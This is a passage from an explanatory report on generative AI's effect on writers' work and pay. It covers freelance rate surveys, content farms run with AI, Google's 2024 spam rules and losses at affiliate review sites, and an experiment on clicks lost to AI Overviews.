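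Low offers to writers are also common in journalism, where search traffic matters less. Of 354 UK freelance journalists who named their lowest offer, 177 had been offered less than 10p a word (Tobitt, 2025, *Half of UK freelance journalists report being offered less than 10p*). In the same survey, by Sheffield Hallam University, 55 percent had earned at least 50p a word for their best-paid work. The Reuters Institute notes that freelance journalism rates are hard to track over time, so these figures can't separate AI's effect from years of low fees.

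### Writers who kept or raised their rates

The best repeated measure comes from ProCopywriters, a British trade body that has surveyed commercial writers ten times. The median freelance day rate was £440 in early 2026, up 10 percent in two years, according to ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026):

| Survey | Respondents | Median freelance day rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 422 | about £400 | |
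| 2025 | 474 | £430 | +7.5% |
| 2026 | 573 | £440 | +2.3% |

The 2024 rate is calculated from the two-year increase. About three quarters of the rise came in the first year, and the latest increase was below British inflation. Van der Luijt's *Why are day rates rising in an age of AI?* (2025) gives a higher 2025 increase of 9 percent, possibly because it uses averages instead of medians. Rates had already risen by £46 between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, according to ProCopywriters' *What's it like to be a copywriter?*.

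ProCopywriters explains the rise by saying that clients now pay more for strategy, and van der Luijt similarly thinks the profession is changing what it sells. Both could be right, but the median would also rise if the cheapest writers left the trade. ProCopywriters surveys whoever responds each year, so it can't tell these explanations apart.

A day rate also doesn't show how many days of work a writer gets. The median freelancer in the 2026 survey earned £33,000, equal to 75 days' work at the median rate. This is only a rough guide, because many freelancers work part-time or charge by the project. Employed copywriters earned a median of £48,000, and ProCopywriters found that only 5 percent of them were considering freelancing, a sharp drop from earlier years.

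Some writers have done well. Mediabistro reports the strongest gains among specialists, with financial technology writers earning up to 95 cents a word, medical writers $60 to $150 an hour, and writers of white papers (long reports that companies publish to win clients) $6,000 or more a month. This is plausible because a mistake about a drug or a loan can cost the client far more than the writer's fee, so the client still wants someone who knows the subject. Specialist knowledge seems to have protected writers better than a good platform record, since Top Rated writers on Upwork lost work too.

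### A writing team reduced to one editor

In 2024 a man using the pseudonym Benjamin Miller told the BBC how his work had changed in stages. Miller led more than 60 writers and editors who published articles to promote a company that packages and resells data, TechSpot reported. In early 2023 his employer decided to use AI to cut costs.

At first, Miller's manager entered a headline into an AI model, which produced an outline. The team wrote articles from these outlines, and Miller did the final edits. A few months later, according to Futurism's *Writing Wrongs*, management had the model write whole articles, and most of the writers lost their jobs. Miller was the only person left to edit the model's drafts.

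This company's published output may have changed little, but human work fell in two steps, first because people no longer planned the articles and then because they no longer wrote them. In the first stage, the employer kept the whole team and AI looked like an aid to its writers. A survey of the company in the spring of 2023 would have found AI in use and no jobs lost.

The account comes from one anonymous person, and the articles that retell it add no independent evidence, but it resembles others. In December 2025, journalist Brian Merchant published accounts from 12 professional copywriters as part of his series *AI Killed My Job*. *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (Willison, 2025) quotes one of them, who had hoped to provide jobs for other people but became someone who edits AI, and who calls the experience dehumanizing. A series with that title attracts people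 who lost work, so although it can show what happened to them, it can't show how common their experience is.

Losing this kind of work can also hurt writers who never thought of it as their profession. Study Hall's *How AI Transformed The SEO Writing Gig* (2025) describes search-optimized articles as steady income that used to subsidize other projects. More than half of about 300 people surveyed by the Freelancers Union said they had lost clients or opportunities to AI. Study Hall also quotes an investor who boasted in 2023 of replacing three part-time writers, who together cost over $3,000 a month, with a 62-cent bill from OpenAI. That bill comes to about 0.02 cents for each dollar saved, compared with 3 cents in Ramp's data, and it leaves out the investor's own time.

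### What editing AI drafts pays

Editing AI drafts has become a normal part of copywriting. According to ProCopywriters' *Seeking Commenters for the 2026 Survey Report* (2026), AI-generated text now appears in nearly three in ten finished pieces, and clients, colleagues or employers require 35 percent of respondents to use AI, up from 19 percent a year earlier. ProCopywriters' *How to make ChatGPT sound like a human* (2025) describes a growing trend of clients hiring copywriters to fix AI text that failed to hold readers, although ProCopywriters, as a trade body for copywriters, has reason to emphasize it.

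Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that freelancers are worse off when their work shifts from writing text to correcting AI drafts. Clients generate routine text themselves, learn to recognize its flaws, and hire a freelancer to correct it for less than they once paid for original work. Freelancers build their skills mostly through paid jobs, so those who only correct drafts get less practice at writing. As models improve, clients will need less correction too, and these freelancers will have lost their writing skill without gaining a new one.

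Translators went through the first part of this change before ChatGPT. When machine translation became good enough to revise, agencies began paying translators to correct its output at a lower rate than for a full translation. Rajpal points out that correcting a fluent but inaccurate text can take more care than translating from scratch.

Rajpal's paper is a position paper that draws on unfinished interviews, and it gives no typical fee or time for editing an AI draft. Neither do the surveys. Whether editing pays worse per hour depends on whether the fee falls by more than the time does. Suppose a writer used to charge $100 for an article that took four hours, and a client now offers $40 to edit an AI draft:

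| Task | Fee | Hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the article | $100 | 4 | $25 |
| Edit a sound draft | $40 | 1 | $40 |
| Check and rebuild a faulty draft | $40 | 2.5 | $16 |

In this example, the writer earns more per hour if the edit takes less than 1 hour and 36 minutes. But even with a sound draft, the writer has to edit two and a half times as many articles to earn the same total. A client who wants the same number of articles as before will pay $60 less for each.

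The closest evidence on time savings comes from an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), in which professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40 percent less time and produced better work. If editing AI drafts saves as much time, a fee cut of more than 40 percent lowers hourly pay. But participants could use ChatGPT as they liked, and a writer who is given someone else's faulty draft may save less time.

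### Clients who cite AI to offer less

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), Naim Bin Hasan, a Syracuse University researcher who spent three years as a platform freelancer, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers from May to August 2025 about how AI had affected their work. Nine worked in marketing and writing, eleven in design and media, and nine in software; one did small website and posting tasks. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups.

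Eleven of the 16 freelancers who saw AI replacing workers expected it to affect beginners, people doing basic tasks such as simple logos and short essays, or people in other fields, rather than themselves. One web developer thought AI was bad for content writers but that web work was still in demand. These freelancers saw using AI and learning new skills as a way to avoid being replaced.

Some also described falling prices. Israt Jahan, who does search engine optimization and social media marketing, said that clients sometimes offer less than she asks and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." Even if the client can't, the threat can lower a freelancer's pay if the freelancer believes it or expects a competitor to accept the lower price. In Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers, similarly describes new technology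 as leverage that employers have over workers.

Hasan calls the larger pattern the adoption bind. Each worker adopts AI to keep up, but clients and competitors have the same tools, so the faster work becomes the basis for a lower price. With made-up numbers for a short article, the bind looks like this:

| Who uses AI | Price | Hours for one writer | That writer's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10 | 2 | $5 |
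| Only this writer | $10 | 1 | $10 |
| Everyone | $5 | 1 | $5 |
| Everyone except this writer | $5 | 2 | $2.50 |

A writer earns twice as much per hour with AI as without it, whatever other writers do, so they all adopt it. Early adopters earn more for a while, but once everyone uses AI, no writer earns more than before and buyers keep the savings.

The example assumes that competition lowers prices in proportion to the time saved. If clients then ordered twice as many articles, writers could work the same hours for the same income. But postings for writing have fallen, so writers probably have fewer hours of work at that hourly pay. The pressure on pay also depends on how easily clients can switch writers. A medical writer with few competitors can keep much of the benefit of the time saved, which fits the gains that Mediabistro reports for specialists.

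Hasan presents the bind as a proposition to test. Only three of the 30 participants directly described price pressure, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. One participant said the price of a logo in his community had fallen from an informal minimum of $5 to between $1 and $3, but he blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then template sites and AI. The participants were mostly students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups, and their accounts of what clients think are secondhand. Testing the proposition would require tracking the price offered for the same task over several years.

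### Freelance writers in Nairobi

The bind also helps explain why a model of freelance work was wrong about writers. In *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) scored the tasks in four kinds of freelance work by how far AI could replace the worker and how much it could help, then combined the scores into a measure of the risk to workers' livelihoods, from −1 to 1. Writing had the lowest risk, at 0.05, and web and software development the highest, at 0.37.

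Latif then compared the model with a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi, Kenya, and 20 follow-up interviews, all from 2024. Writers were the most worried about losing work to AI:

| Type of work | Risk in the model (−1 to 1) | Average concern (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.05 | 2.44 |
| Virtual assistance | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Transcription | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| Web and software development | 0.37 | 2.00 |

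The figures on concern come from only 41 people, about ten in each field, so the difference in concern between writers and developers could be due to chance. But job postings on the large platforms support the writers' concern, because demand for writing fell at least as fast as demand for software work.

Two choices in the model made writing look safe. First, it treats AI's help with drafting as protection for the writer, so drafting has a risk of only 0.09, compared with 0.90 for proofreading. The adoption bind suggests the opposite, since a tool that helps writers draft faster also makes it easier for clients to draft for themselves. Second, the model counts AI's help with unpaid tasks, such as writing proposals and sending invoices, as offsetting lost paid work. These tasks make up 35 percent of freelance writing in the model, the highest share of the four. But writing proposals faster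 helps a writer little if every competitor does too, and the number of applications per job on Freelancer.com doubled after ChatGPT's release.

Latif suggests that cheap platform labor may delay automation, because a client who already pays little saves little by switching. This argument is less persuasive for bulk text, because even a $5 article costs a hundred times as much as a 5-cent AI article. Low pay therefore protects a writer only if the client values the difference in quality or doesn't want to manage the AI.

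Some clients returned. Theo, a software and web developer, told Latif in March 2024 that work had fallen off at first, especially in writing, until clients noticed problems with quality and wanted someone to edit the text. By the end of September he was struggling to find software work like his earlier jobs and was considering video editing and marketing. Nearly four fifths of those surveyed thought they could move to other work if AI took over part of their jobs, though Theo's experience shows that work in the new field can decline too.

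### Why official statistics show little change

Official US figures for writers look stable. In *Writers and Authors*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 140,300 jobs in 2025 and expects about 500 fewer by 2035, while total employment grows 3 percent. It expects AI to reduce demand for writers, but online media and advertising to keep needing them. The median wage was $76,910 in May 2025, close to the $77,920 for editors and well above the $50,980 for all workers. It had risen about 4 percent from $73,690 in May 2023, slightly less than consumer prices.

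The bureau's median wage describes roughly 49,000 employees. Its wage survey doesn't cover the self-employed, who make up about 65 percent of writers and are the most likely to have lost work. The lowest-paid tenth of employees earned less than $44,310. A Textbroker writer paid 1.1 cents a word would have to write about 4 million words a year to earn that much, or 16,000 every working day.

The job count includes the self-employed but doesn't measure hours or orders, so a self-employed writer who loses half her clients still counts as one job. People who write articles to supplement another income may not appear as writers at all. A reporter who loses evening blog work, for example, still counts as a reporter. Many freelancers who write for American clients live abroad, so their losses don't appear in US statistics.

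If all 60 people on Miller's team had been US employees, their dismissal would have reduced the number of employed writers by only about 0.1 percent. Payroll employment can even rise while freelance work falls, for example when a company replaces its Upwork writers with one employee who uses AI.

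## Content farms run with AI

Content farms had more reason than most buyers of writing to switch to AI. They earn money when someone opens a page, so an article only has to attract the click and hold the reader for a few seconds. AI made these sites so cheap that thousands of new ones opened. Some owners dismissed writers, but most of the sites probably never earned enough to pay any.

### From an expired domain to a page with advertisements

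Nebojša Vujinović, a Serbian DJ known as Vujo, was running content farms long before ChatGPT. Kate Knibbs profiled him for Wired in 2024, and both described his business that week in On the Media's public-radio interview *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*. He said he owned more than 2,000 websites, and Knibbs confirmed at least a few dozen.

He buys between one and ten abandoned domains a day on auction sites such as GoDaddy, because a new site ranks far below older ones in Google's results. Google treats links from respected sites as a sign of quality, so whatever he publishes at an address that already has such links has a better chance of ranking. He gave the example of a closed restaurant whose site the BBC and the New Yorker had once linked to. His purchases include The Hairpin, a defunct women's blog, and the English-language address of Apple Daily, a pro-democracy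 newspaper in Hong Kong that closed after its founder's arrest.

He then picks subjects that many people search for and that won't put off advertisers, which rules out politics. The Frisky, his most popular site, got much of its search traffic from questions about bra sizes. Apple Daily's old web address carried username ideas and birthday wishes for teachers.

French operators choose subjects to suit Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles on phones. Frightening headlines attract clicks there, and some operators make them up. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) reports that Discover recommended false stories claiming that France would abolish banknotes and stop grandparents from giving money to their grandchildren.

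More than ten people used to work on The Frisky every day. By early 2024 Vujinović's staff were typing prompts into ChatGPT and, he said, fact-checking the results. According to Knibbs, 12 posts that used to take four hours now took 40 seconds, which left no time for checking.

Advertising networks such as Google's AdSense automatically place ads around the text. Vujinović also sells sponsored posts, many of them to sex-toy companies, and other operators sell links to sites that want to rank higher in search results.

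### The 404 Media test

In June 2024 a reporter at 404 Media, a technology news site run by four journalists, tried to replace his own newsroom with a site of this kind. A search of Fiverr for "automated news" found 471 freelancers, and one for "autoblog" found 606. They charged between $10 and $300 per site. He hired a seller in Turkey who advertised a price of $100 but charged $250 because the basic package did not include AI.

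Two days later the site was running, after less than an hour of the reporter's own time. On June 17 it posted 53 articles. Software collected new stories from Wired, CNET, The Verge, Forbes and 404 Media itself, and ChatGPT rewrote them. The reporter found no factual errors, though some of the rewrites referred to "the author" without naming him. The costs were small:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Freelancer's fee | $250.00 |
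| Domain name and a year of hosting | $59.88 |
| Plugin that collects and posts articles | $42.00 |
| Tax and service fees (the remainder) | $13.75 |
| Total | $365.63 |

OpenAI's charge for each article is not in the total, because the newsroom already had an account.

Much of this automation is older than ChatGPT. The plugin has been on sale since 2011 and has sold almost 40,000 copies. Buyers used to combine it with a "spinner", a program that swaps words for synonyms so that a copied article looks new. People were running such sites without writers before language models could write well.

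### Cost and revenue per article

The best comparison for the cost of human writing is a British clickbait site that Fleming-Brown (2024) describes in *Scroll model*. He worked there as a student, writing a 400-word article every 45 minutes for nine hours, and received £125 for all 12, or about £10.40 ($13.40) each. At that pace and pay, posting 53 articles a day would take about six writers working five-day weeks and cost about $700 a day, nearly twice the price of 404 Media's whole site.

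The revenue side is less certain. AJ Kohn, a search consultant, told 404 Media that such a site might earn $20 per thousand views and could easily get 500,000 clicks before Google noticed it, for a total of about $10,000. Suppose the site lasts 90 days and posts 53 articles a day. That makes 4,770 articles with about 105 visits each:

| | AI writes the articles | People write them at £125 for 12 |
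|---|---|---|
| Cost per article | 8 cents, plus OpenAI's charge | $13.40 |
| Revenue per article | $2.10 | $2.10 |
| Visits needed to break even | 4 | 670 |
| Result for the whole site | about $9,600 profit | about $54,000 loss |

By the break-even rule, an owner paying human writers would publish only articles likely to draw more than 670 visits. Nobody would therefore have paid a person to write most of the AI site's articles.

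Kohn's $10,000 figure is also for a successful site, and few sites succeed. 404 Media's site had almost no visitors before the reporter hid it from the public. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French technology site Next, has tracked AI-generated news sites since early 2024. Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, reported that 251 of the 8,900 sites Next had found had ever been among the 1,000 sites Discover recommended most. If those 251 each earned $10,000 and the others earned nothing, the average site made $282, less than 404 Media's site had cost.

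The same odds are profitable for someone who builds sites without hired help and pays about $60 a year for a domain name and hosting. That helps explain why operators run dozens of sites and expect most of them to fail. The real odds are somewhat better, because a site that never appears in Discover can still earn money from ordinary searches or by selling links.

### Counting the sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has counted AI content farms since 2023. Its first count was 49 sites in seven languages, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. The count had reached 150 when NewsGuard opened a public tracker, MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation* reported, and beSpacific's *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* quotes a later figure of 794. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, gives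 a count of 3,006 in March 2026, and Jordaan's *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (2026) gives 3,749 by July.

The tracker lists a site only if it meets four conditions:

- AI clearly produces a substantial part of the content.
- There is strong evidence that the site publishes it without significant human oversight.
- An average reader could assume that people wrote it.
- The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

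The definition that NewsGuard (2026) published in March, when it launched a detection service for advertisers, omits the second condition. The service flags sites with an AI detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and analysts then review them. NewsGuard's early finds included sites with chatbot error messages in their articles. A detector also catches sites without such obvious signs, so some of the growth since then probably comes from better detection and a broader definition.

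NewsGuard sells the service, which gives it a reason to stress how fast the problem is growing. In March it estimated that the count was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month, but the rise from 3,006 to 3,749 by mid-July averages about 185 a month, unless the July figure was already out of date. The count also includes sites that aren't businesses, such as 358 that NewsGuard links to a pro-Russian influence operation.

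NewsGuard's figure is far too low as a total, though. Manach knew of 70 sites at the beginning of 2024 and more than 4,000 by July 2025. A year later he had found about 15,000, mostly in French, roughly four times as many as NewsGuard had found in 16 languages. Jordaan reports that fewer than 300 operators, mostly individuals or tiny firms, run over three quarters of them. That is at least 37 sites per operator on average.

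### How much advertising money the farms attract

Over two months, NewsGuard found ads from 141 well-known brands on AI content farms built mainly to carry advertisements. It has not counted how much advertisers spend on these sites. Most of the brands did not choose the sites, because automated systems place ads with little regard for a site's quality. One farm invented a story that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship, though Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. Ads for Expedia, AT&T and YouTube ran beside the story.

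French audience figures allow a rough estimate of these sites' advertising revenue. Médiamétrie, which measures French media audiences, tracks what a panel of 20,000 people read online. In October 2025 the AI-generated sites that its panel visited had about 4.36 million page views a day. At Kohn's rate of $20 per thousand views, that is about $87,000 a day, or $32 million a year. At $5 per thousand, it is about $8 million a year. The lower rate seems more realistic for most of these sites, because visitors spent 25 seconds on a page, against 68 seconds on ordinary news sites, and advertisers pay less for pages that people leave quickly.

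That money is very unevenly divided. Of the sites the panel visited, 87 percent had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month, while the largest had 4.4 million. Jordaan reports that one site earned more than $2 million in three months. At Kohn's rate, earning that much would take about 1.1 million page views a day, a quarter of the October total for all the sites, so it must be a rare case.

New entrants also compete with one another for readers. Early operators sold YouTube tutorials on how to get into Discover. By mid-2025, some of them told Manach that the French market was overcrowded and that they had begun targeting other countries.

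### Sites that close and operators that continue

Individual farms often lose their traffic quickly. The Frisky was already losing visitors in early 2024, and Kohn said many such sites work only for a short time. Operators often move to a new web address after someone exposes them, which is why Manach keeps his full list secret. Harrison Dupré's *An Entire "Local Newspaper" Just Shut Down* reported that the South Florida Standard, a supposed local newspaper with nonexistent reporters, closed after journalists investigated it.

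The farms' combined audience has kept growing. The French sites reached 14 to 16 million people a month between January and October 2025. By April 2026 they reached 23 million, more than a third of the population, according to GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a press release from a trade body for online publishers. Some of the increase may come from a change in the sample, which now also includes sites that Microsoft's news portal MSN recommends. The farms may also depend less on Google, whose share of their traffic fell from 77 percent to a little over 60, while the share from Meta, the owner of Facebook, rose from 10 to 17 percent.

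The largest operation to come to light in 2026 bought publications that already had readers. Brown Brothers Media, run by three Australian brothers, acquired the news sites Space Daily, Silicon Canals and VegOut and filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month, according to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). The company said in 2025 that its network had passed 50 million page views a month. If so, that traffic was worth $250,000 to $1 million a month at $5 to $20 per thousand views.

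Brown Brothers Media seemed to get most of its traffic from Google. Google took no lasting action when reporters asked about the company, but appeared to do so after they published their findings. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that the company had stopped publishing by the end of September 2026, at least for the time being. By then it had built a large audience over about two years.

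### How many writers the farms replaced

Some of these farms replaced people with AI. Brown Brothers Media had relied on low-paid gig writers in Vietnam, the Philippines and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to AV Club's *Read This*. Former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian that the company dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI. A few months later, one of the founders, Justin Brown, warned in a YouTube video that writers should be "scared right now". Manach also found former news sites that replaced their journalists with AI without telling readers.

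In Vujinović's case, it is less clear whether AI replaced workers. He told On the Media that he might hate AI, especially if it cost people their jobs, but he did not say what had become of the ten or more people who used to work on The Frisky. He guessed that the site earned $100,000 a year, a figure the program could not verify. Split among ten people, that is $10,000 each before other costs, so the site might have had to cut staff even without ChatGPT.

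The AI farms that cut jobs are mainly those that had an audience and a payroll before AI arrived, and they are a small minority of the sites on these lists. Counting every AI farm as a lost newsroom would therefore overstate the losses. Multiplying NewsGuard's 3,749 sites by the six writers needed to post 53 articles a day gives more than 22,000 jobs, but a site that earns $2 from an article could never have paid $13 for it, and someone running 37 sites alone would never have hired 200 people.

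New farms could still take work from writers by drawing readers away from the publishers that employ them. In France that effect looks small so far. In October 2025 the AI sites had about 2.5 percent as many page views as ordinary news sites, and people spent about 1 percent as much time on them. Most of their visitors also read an ordinary news site on the same day. The loss could be larger for publishers that rely heavily on Discover, where the farms compete with them for places.

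The human work that remains at the farms is mostly buying domains, choosing subjects, writing prompts and selling advertising. Building the sites has become a small freelance trade, sold on Fiverr alongside the kind of writing that the sites replace. Builders are paid once for a site that can go on publishing for years.

Harrison Dupré reports in *Quartz Fires All Writers After Move to AI Slop* that Quartz, once a respected business publication, turned to AI-generated articles before its owner sold it and almost the whole editorial team lost their jobs. Waugh (2026) found in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that by October 2026 one person working with AI was producing most of the site, at more than 50 stories a day. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes for each story, about a fifth of the time Fleming-Brown had for his.

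## Affiliate sites, Google's rules and falling search traffic

Unlike a content farm, an affiliate site earns money only if readers trust its reviews enough to buy. Publishers' first attempts to fill affiliate pages with AI text were small and embarrassing. Google hurt these sites more than those attempts did, first with new rules in 2024 and then by showing AI-written answers above its search results. Both changes cut visits, which reduced demand for new articles.

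### AI text at CNET and Sports Illustrated

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began using AI to draft short explainers for its personal-finance section, CNET Money. Editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo said the tool was an "internally designed AI engine" and not ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*. CNET published 77 of these articles, about 1 percent of its content, under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers had to click on the byline to learn that AI was involved, PBS reported.

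CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* recounts that Futurism revealed the test in January 2023 and found errors in one article. The article told readers that $10,000 deposited at 3 percent interest would earn $10,300 in a year, instead of $300. CNET paused the tool and audited all 77 articles. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that it corrected 41 of them and edited some for plagiarism. Guglielmo said only a small number needed substantial correction. But CNET's editors had already reviewed the drafts before publication, and the audit must have used up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

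That November, Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews under the names of invented writers, with AI-generated portraits. According to PBS, the magazine's publisher said that a contractor, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the reviews and assured it that people had written them.

Neither case shows how many writers AI replaced, if any. CNET's test was tiny, and AdVon may have paid people to write the reviews. Sports Illustrated was following a common arrangement in affiliate publishing, in which an outside company produces the text and an established publication runs it under its own name, because Google tends to rank pages on trusted sites higher. Google set out to stop this practice the following spring.

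### Google's rules of March and November 2024

On March 5, 2024, Google announced a change to its ranking systems that aimed to cut low-quality, unoriginal results by 40 percent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google March 2024 Core Update*. It set out three new spam rules the same day, in Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024):

- Expired domain abuse is buying a lapsed web address and filling it with low-value pages that benefit from its old reputation, as Vujinović does.
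- Scaled content abuse is producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people, software or both write them.
- Site reputation abuse is placing third-party pages on a trusted site so that they rank higher than they would elsewhere.

Google's rule on scaled content, which does not ban AI text, extended an older rule about automatically generated pages to cover pages mass-produced by hand. Demand Media's thousands of keyword-driven articles a day might have broken it, even though freelancers wrote them.

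Affiliate publishers suffered most from the rule on site reputation abuse. When it took effect on May 5, 2024, it covered only third-party pages that a site hosted without close oversight, and the first penalties fell largely on sections offering voucher codes. On November 19 Google extended the rule to such pages regardless of oversight. It wrote in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that "no amount of first-party involvement" changes the third-party nature of the content.

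Google enforced the rule through manual actions, which are penalties that its staff apply to a particular site or section. In *Google search change hits publisher Black Friday e-commerce revenue*, Tobitt (2024) reported that the penalties came days before Black Friday and hit the review sections of Forbes, CNN, the Wall Street Journal and others. Barry Adams, a search consultant to news publishers, told Tobitt that Google had penalized dozens of publishers' sites, perhaps hundreds.

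### How much traffic the penalties removed

Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, estimates how many visits sites get from Google. Its US figures for six review sites appear in the analysis by Halevi (2026), in *Three Sites That Ruled Product Reviews. Google Killed Them in 18 Months*:

| Site | Peak monthly visits | February 2026 | Share kept | Google penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
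| Forbes Advisor | 23.6 million | 2.28 million | 10% | Yes |
| CNN Underscored | 3.2 million | 1.26 million | 39% | Yes |
| WSJ Buy Side | about 1.7 million | 384,000 | 23% | Yes |
| NerdWallet | 25.1 million | 7.8 million | 31% | No |
| Wirecutter (New York Times) | 15.9 million | 8.0 million | 50% | No |
| The Strategist (New York magazine) | 3.82 million | 662,000 | 17% | No |

Forbes Advisor fell to about 11,000 visits within three months of its penalty, and CNN Underscored fell to 945 within one month. Both later recovered some of their traffic. Two review sites that the advertising company Taboola supplied for Time and the Associated Press closed. The Wall Street Journal found that traffic to review sites such as CNN Underscored had dropped more than 25 percent in a year, according to EMARKETER's *Google updates rules on product-review site rankings in search*. That drop is much smaller,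 perhaps because the figure also includes readers who don't come from Google.

Halevi concludes that Google spared publishers whose own staff wrote the reviews and punished those that outsourced them. Wirecutter and the Strategist fit this pattern. But Adams told Tobitt that some of the penalized reviews were written by direct employees who had used the products.

By February 2026 the Strategist, which Google never penalized, had also kept a smaller share of its peak traffic than CNN Underscored. Halevi blames AI answers for the losses at unpenalized sites. This is hard to confirm with Ahrefs' traffic estimates, which are based mainly on where a site's pages rank, so a lower estimate could mean that the pages had dropped in the search results.

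Wirecutter and the Strategist gained visitors when their rivals lost them, reaching 14.8 million and 3.8 million visits in December 2024. Together, that is less than the 26.8 million visits that Forbes Advisor and CNN Underscored lost, so the two sites can't have gained all of those visits. Some of the rest probably went to worse pages. Adams said that mass-produced text, likely written by AI, now dominated many product searches. If he is right, Google's penalties moved some readers from human-written reviews to AI-written ones.

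Freelancers also lost work because of the penalties. In December 2024 Forbes stopped hiring freelancers for its review section, Forbes Vetted, and an editor cited Google's policy, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Forbes Fires Freelancers Over Google's Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (2024). Less than two weeks earlier, Google had added a note that freelance content alone does not break the policy. The Wall Street Journal moved Buy Side from freelancers to full-time staff. On a freelance platform, both decisions would look the same as replacing writers with AI.

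### How often AI articles reach the top of Google

In *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the search-marketing agency Graphite tested whether AI-written articles rank well. Its researchers searched Google for 31,493 keywords in June 2025 and collected the first two pages of results. They kept the English-language articles and lists, split each into 500-word pieces and ran the pieces through an AI detector made by the company Surfer. They counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of it to AI.

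They also turned 100 keywords in each of ten subject categories into questions, put them to ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and classified the articles that the two services cited. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human-written articles and missed 0.6 percent of AI ones, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). These error rates allow a correction:

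true AI share = (share flagged − 4.2%) ÷ (99.4% − 4.2%)

| Articles | Flagged as AI | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All Google results collected | 14% | about 10% |
| First result only | 7% | about 3% |
| Cited by ChatGPT or Perplexity | 18% | about 14% |

The corrected figures may be too low because Graphite measured the 0.6 percent miss rate only on text from one model, GPT-4o. The agency also didn't study AI drafts that people had heavily edited, and it thinks these may do better.

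Graphite estimates separately that about half of new web articles are AI-generated, so AI articles are underrepresented in the search results. This doesn't prove that Google penalizes AI writing, because operators put much of it on new or obscure sites, which rank poorly whoever writes the text. When Graphite compared a human and an AI page for the same keyword, the human page usually ranked higher, but that comparison also doesn't account for the sites' reputations.

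Affiliate publishers face more AI competition than most publishers. Graphite's earlier *Pure AI Content Rarely Ranks* found that purely AI-generated pages made up about 3 percent of search results overall but 8 percent in commerce. The higher commerce figure fits Adams's complaint about product searches.

### Who judges the text

A publisher that orders a product review cares mainly about where Google will rank it, and Google can change its ranking standards overnight. According to Halevi, CNN Underscored lost nearly all its search visitors within a day of Google's November 2024 rule change, though its reviews had not changed.

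On August 28, 2026, Google announced in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* that from August 30 these penalties would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area. It wanted to settle a European Commission investigation that could have ended in a fine, according to The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. A review that ranks well in Germany can now be missing from results in the United States.

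Google's control over search rankings makes the market for writers a poor guide to how good AI writing has become. If Google's systems demote AI text, publishers have a reason to keep paying people even where a model writes as well. If Google began to rank AI text on equal terms with human writing, many writers could lose work within weeks, even if the models had not improved.

### AI answers above the search results

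Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States on May 15, 2024. These summaries, which its language model writes from web pages, usually appear above the ordinary results. Google extended them to European Union countries in early 2025.

The best measurement of how AI Overviews affect clicks is a randomized experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used Google's chatbot-style AI Mode. More than 95 percent of participants in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

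| Searches | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| That triggered an AI Overview: clicks to other sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| That triggered an AI Overview: ended without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| That triggered none: clicks to other sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 (could be chance) |

AI Overviews therefore cut clicks by 38 percent on the searches where they appeared. A revised version of the paper puts the fall at 39.8 percent, according to PPC Land. They appeared on about 42 percent of searches, so the average effect is smaller:

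with AI Overviews: 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.525 clicks per search

without them: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.622 clicks per search

That is a loss of about 16 percent across all searches, but it depends heavily on what people search for. In the revised version, informational searches lost many clicks, while searches by people ready to buy showed no clear loss, though there were few such searches. How-to articles are therefore more exposed than pages for people ready to buy.

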